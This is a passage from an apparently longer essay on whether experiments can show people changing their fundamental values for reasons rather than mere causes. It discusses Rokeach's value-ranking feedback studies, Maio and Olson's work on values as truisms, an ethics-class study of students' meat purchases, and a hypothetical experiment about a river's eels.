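Psychologists can give groups of people different parts of a message and compare how much each group changes. We can't make that comparison with Frank, because he can't repeat the train ride in the same tender mood without hearing the tenant's stories. But psychologists usually record answers on a questionnaire, and it takes some argument to infer a fundamental end from those answers.

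### Showing people a conflict in their own values

In 1966 the psychologist Milton Rokeach began a long series of experiments on value change at Michigan State University. He thought a person has thousands of attitudes to particular things but only a few dozen values, which determine those attitudes. Some values are standards for how to behave, and others, which he called terminal values, are states worth aiming at. In the experiments, he tried to make people aware of an existing inconsistency among their values and attitudes.

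*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes the main experiment. Students ranked 18 terminal values, including pleasure, family security, freedom and equality. They guessed how other students at the university had ranked them, and then saw the real averages, with freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter said this suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. The students then said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement, and saw that its opponents had ranked equality very low while its activists had ranked it above freedom. The experimenter asked whether the opponents cared about no one's freedom but their own. Finally, the students compared these figures with their own rankings. A control group only ranked the values.

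The students ranked the values again after three weeks, three to five months, and 15 to 17 months. On average, freedom and equality had generally risen in their rankings, with no similar change in the control group. By the two later dates, the students' attitudes to race had also become more egalitarian than the control group's. As late as 21 months after the session, they were more likely to have done things such as joining the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation.

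These effects lasted a long time given that they came from a single session, but a ranking reveals little about fundamental ends. A man may want national security, which is on Rokeach's list of terminal values, only to keep his family safe. Equality can rise in a ranking just because pleasure has fallen. Two people can also give equality the same rank and mean different things by it. McLellan found that among students who ranked equality in the top third, those who reasoned about morality from their own principles had the most egalitarian views on race.

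The value labels are also vague, and many people told Rokeach that they had ranked them more or less at random. His experimenter, in effect, told students that ranking equality low meant not caring about other people's freedom. A student who had always cared about other people's freedom, but had counted it under "freedom", might move equality up just to make his view clear, without any change in his fundamental goals.

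Joining the NAACP is harder to explain this way because it takes time and money. But a student who already wanted other people to be free might join after thinking about how to help. That would be a new derived goal. The experiment therefore measured stated rankings and some behaviour that could come from either a new fundamental goal or an old one.

Rokeach thought the students changed their values because they became dissatisfied with themselves. A student who thinks of himself as fair-minded notices that he has ranked equality near the bottom, feels uncomfortable and moves it up. If he sees that being fair partly means caring how other people are treated, he has a reason to value equality more, much as Tom's regard for honesty gave him a reason to change his idea of fatherhood. If he moves it up only to stop feeling uncomfortable, the discomfort causes the change without giving him a reason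 to value equality. Rokeach's theory covers both cases without distinguishing them. It also assumes that most students saw themselves as egalitarian, which McLellan admits nobody in this line of research had yet measured.

### Taking the message apart

McLellan tried to find out which parts of the message produced its effect. The full version gave students their own ranking, other students' rankings and the experimenter's comments. He randomly assigned students to receive all three, two of them, or only the average rankings without comments, as a control. In all, 287 white students completed the study. The table gives the average ranks four weeks after the session, adjusted for differences beforehand. A rank of 1 is the most important and 18 the least.

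| What students received | Students | Rank of equality | Rank of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56 | 7.55 | 4.87 |
| Others' rankings and comments | 57 | 8.60 | 4.33 |
| Own and others' rankings, no comments | 62 | 9.17 | 5.52 |
| Own ranking and comments | 58 | 9.14 | 5.95 |
| Control group | 54 | 9.42 | 5.75 |

Compared with the control group, students who received the full message ranked equality 1.87 places higher and freedom 0.88 places higher. Those who hadn't ranked their own values in the session ranked freedom 1.42 places higher, but their gain of 0.82 places for equality was not statistically significant. Among students who didn't receive the comments, or didn't see other students' rankings, neither value moved by as much as a third of a place.

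Even the largest effect was modest. Students who received the full message ranked equality 0.56 places lower over the three weeks before the session, possibly by chance. They then ranked it 1.52 places higher, which left it 0.96 places above where it had started.

McLellan thinks that seeing other students' rankings helped people understand what their own rankings meant, and that the experimenter's comments kept them from overlooking an unwelcome inconsistency. He adds that suggestion alone can't explain the change, because the comments had no effect without the other rankings. But the two together may make a stronger suggestion than either alone. Students heard the experimenter criticise a pattern of values and saw that civil rights activists didn't share it. They may have moved towards people they wanted to resemble, as a man might come to love opera because his new friends do.

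The 62 students who interpreted the figures for themselves are the most informative group, because they saw the same evidence of a conflict and hardly changed. Perhaps they needed someone to point out what the evidence implied. Or perhaps they already understood it, but would have changed only if someone had reproached them.

Brown changed the subject of Rokeach's argument instead. When he replaced "freedom" with "happiness", people still ranked equality higher over six weeks, though their attitude to civil rights didn't become more favourable. When he replaced "civil rights" as well, the effect disappeared. If noticing an inconsistency were enough, the second version should have worked too. Brown concluded that mentioning civil rights had made people feel selfish, which changed their rankings. He may be right, but people can also have good reason to feel selfish, as when someone realises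 that he has never cared whether his black neighbours could vote.

In another experiment that McLellan describes, Waddell tried to make black students at a southern university more militant. He suggested to them that black students who ranked "a world at peace" first cared more about peace than about the oppression of black people. Students who ranked their values again immediately afterwards differed from a control group, but those who did so three or six weeks later did not. The first group may have given the answer the experimenter seemed to want, so it is risky to rely on changes measured immediately.

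In the other, Hollen tested whether a change in a value spreads to attitudes that depend on it. Students read part of a speech on the importance of "a world of beauty", and came to rank it higher. Changes in their other attitudes were closely related to how useful they thought each thing was for achieving beauty. We would expect this if derived goals rest on higher ones, as when Helen's greater love of birds made her want to keep the hedge. But the speaker also mentioned that young, educated people valued beauty more than the public did. The students were young and educated, so they may have been persuaded by his reasons or by learning what people like them valued.

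### Looking for reasons

People often use values as premises in an argument. For example, one person opposes abortion because of the sanctity of life, and another supports it because of freedom (Maio, 2002, *Values*). They may never have asked what supports these values. *Values as truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) proposed that values are truisms, beliefs that are widely shared and that people rarely question. If so, people should have few reasons ready for them. When Maio and Olson asked people to analyse their reasons for particular values, the values changed. In a second experiment, this happened only when the researchers hadn't given people support for the values.

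People may have revised their values without discovering that those values were groundless. Someone who wants other people to be free for its own sake has no further want to cite as a reason, and this isn't evidence against her value. People may also start judging a value by whichever reason is easiest to put into words. For example, a man who can say only that loyalty is useful at work might begin to see it as a means to something else, even though he would never have left a friend in trouble.

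The third experiment gives this worry some support. After people analysed their reasons, their ratings of values predicted their relevant attitudes less well than before, but only among high self-monitors, who adjust their behaviour to suit the people around them. If these people had found out what they really valued, their new ratings should have predicted their attitudes at least as well as the old ones. Looking for reasons seems to have disturbed their answers more than it corrected them.

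All three experiments measured how people rated values. The second comes closer to separating reasons from causes, because it compares people who have arguments for a value with people who don't. But people might hold on to a value because the arguments convinced them, or because they took the arguments as a sign that the researchers approved of it. Giving another group equally long but irrelevant arguments would help distinguish these explanations.

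Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, gave people something much closer to a reason to revise a moral principle, a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to do what produces the most good. A well-known dilemma of this kind concerns a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy man for his organs. In two experiments, people's judgement about the dilemma they were given contradicted a utilitarian principle that they otherwise strongly endorsed. They became less convinced of the principle, and remained so after considering the case.

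This resembles a single step of reflective equilibrium. If the surgeon should not kill the man, then the principle that people should always do whatever produces the most good is false. A person who is more confident in the judgment about the surgeon than in the principle therefore has good reason to doubt the principle.

Such a story is also horrible, which might turn people against any principle that sounds cold. Researchers could check by telling some people an equally gruesome story in which the principle agrees with most people's judgment, such as one about a surgeon cutting off a trapped man's leg to save his life. If only the first kind of story weakens people's belief in the principle, the contradiction is probably responsible. Even then, the change would be in a moral belief. Somebody could abandon the principle and still want as many people as possible to live, just as Martin could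 believe that the bog was good without caring what happened to it.

### What students bought for lunch

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, looked at what people did as well as what they said. They studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the others covered charity. The groups covering meat read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the meat industry makes animals suffer a great deal and that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify this. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a short video with footage from factory farms.

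Before the study, Cokelet and Singer expected the students to buy much less meat. Their collaborator Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because philosophy professors are more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but report eating about as much of it.

About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students, and focused on those of at least $4.99 to exclude most snacks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. The effect showed no sign of fading over several weeks. Only one student seems to have become a vegetarian, so the fall came mostly from many students eating a little less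 meat.

In another part of the study, students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Only a third used them, and 10 per cent of each group chose a meal without meat or fish. With so few vouchers used, this result can't rule out a difference of about six percentage points.

Purchases are good evidence of derived goals, but a person might buy the same things whether or not her fundamental values had changed. If a student who had always hated cruelty to animals learned from Rachels how pigs live, only her derived goals would need to change, as with the diner who heard about the old fish. But Rachels also claims that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering, which could lead a student to care more about animals than she had before.

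It is also unclear from the records whether the argument persuaded anyone to buy less meat. If it did, students who thought that eating such meat was unethical should have bought noticeably less of it than the others. The correlation between this opinion and the share of purchases with meat was only −0.13, so differences in opinion accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in purchases. The correlation may be weak partly because a few recorded lunches are only a rough guide to somebody's diet. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think that emotion and social influence may have mattered as well as argument.

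All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic. In one assistant's groups, 27 per cent of students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 59 per cent in another's. Some assistants may have explained the argument better, and some may have made vegetarians seem more likeable. The video can't explain the whole difference in opinion between the meat and charity groups, because among students who skipped their video, 38 per cent of the meat group and 27 per cent of the charity group agreed. The researchers also couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

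The students who discussed charity had read an article by Singer against spending money on luxuries, but they were less inclined to say they would avoid luxuries than the students who discussed meat. Perhaps they resented the criticism. Or perhaps Singer had made a vague goal more definite by counting $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury, and they hadn't realised how much they would have to give up.

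In a later study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss Rachels's article, and showed half of them the video. Faunalytics, a research group that works for animal advocates, reports in a summary with the same title that 39 per cent pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. In some discussion groups nobody took the pledge, and in one 81 per cent did, which the teaching assistants thought was probably due to social pressure. The 113 students with dining records bought markedly less meat after the class. Because only half the students saw the video, its effect can be separated from that of the lesson. But the video both informs people about how animals live and upsets them, so this comparison alone can't show which of these changed their behaviour.

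### When people's surroundings change too

These experiments changed only what people heard for an hour or so. Emigrating changes a person's job, neighbours and perhaps language, so it seems likely to change their values more, but it is harder to tell what caused the change.

Bardi and Goodwin define a change in a value as a change in how important people rate or rank it on a questionnaire because, they argue, people know their values and can report them. Maio and Olson's results cast some doubt on this, because people's reports changed when they thought about their reasons. Bardi and Goodwin also distinguish changes in a population's average from changes within individuals. If five of ten emigrants come to rate security one point higher and the other five rate it one point lower, everyone has changed but the average is the same.

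Suppose Ana moves abroad and two years later rates security higher than she did before she left. She may have learned how much security is worth by living among strangers. She may have less money and so be short of security, which she always wanted. She may have picked up her neighbours' way of answering such questions. Or her values may have already been changing, and that is why she left. All four explanations fit the same two ratings, so we can't tell from the ratings whether she has a new fundamental end, a new derived goal or only a new way of answering the question.

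If a country gave out visas by lottery, researchers could find out whether emigrating changed people's answers by comparing the winners with applicants who lost. Comparing Ana with people who stayed at home wouldn't show this, because she chose to go and they didn't. Even the lottery comparison wouldn't show whether the emigrants had learned something that supported the change or had only got used to different company.

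### An experiment that could tell a reason from a cause

The word "eels" reminded the man of his grandfather, so he would have grown attached to the river whatever he read about the eels. A better experiment would change the facts about the eels while still mentioning them, and separately change how moving the account is.

Suppose two surveys disagree. One reports that the river holds the last eels in the county, and the other that eels are common everywhere. The researchers randomly give each person one of the surveys, either in plain words or with a touching story about an old man who fished there with his grandson. A month later each person receives £20 and can give any of it to a fund that protects the river. The average gifts might be as follows, in invented figures:

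| | Plain account | Moving account |
|---|---|---|
| The river has the last eels | £8 | £11 |
| Eels are common everywhere | £4 | £7 |

The eels' rarity adds £4 however the researchers present it, and the story adds £3 whatever the facts are. People in this example respond partly to a reason, the rarity, and partly to a mere cause, the story. If everybody were like the grandson, the two rows would be the same. If people were like Frank, who needed both the stories and his mood, most of the difference would be in the top right cell. The averages would show whether the content mattered to the group, but not what had influenced any particular person.

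The researchers could then tell some people that the survey they read was unreliable, and others that the story was about a different river. Reversal alone is a poor test of a reason, as the grieving man showed, but the researchers could compare the effects of the two corrections. People who gave because the eels were rare should give less if they learn the survey was unreliable, but keep giving as before if they learn the story was about a different river.

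The gifts might still come from an old wish to save rare animals, with the river only as a means. The researchers could test this by waiting until a reserve had taken in the eels, and then offering people another £20. Those who had wanted only to save the eels would no longer have a reason to give to the river. Anyone who kept giving would seem to care about the river apart from the eels, but the eels' rarity could no longer support that concern. They might have started walking there and found other things to value in the river, or they might be like the miser and still want what had once been useful. The researchers would have to ask what they now saw in the river, and test that in the same way.
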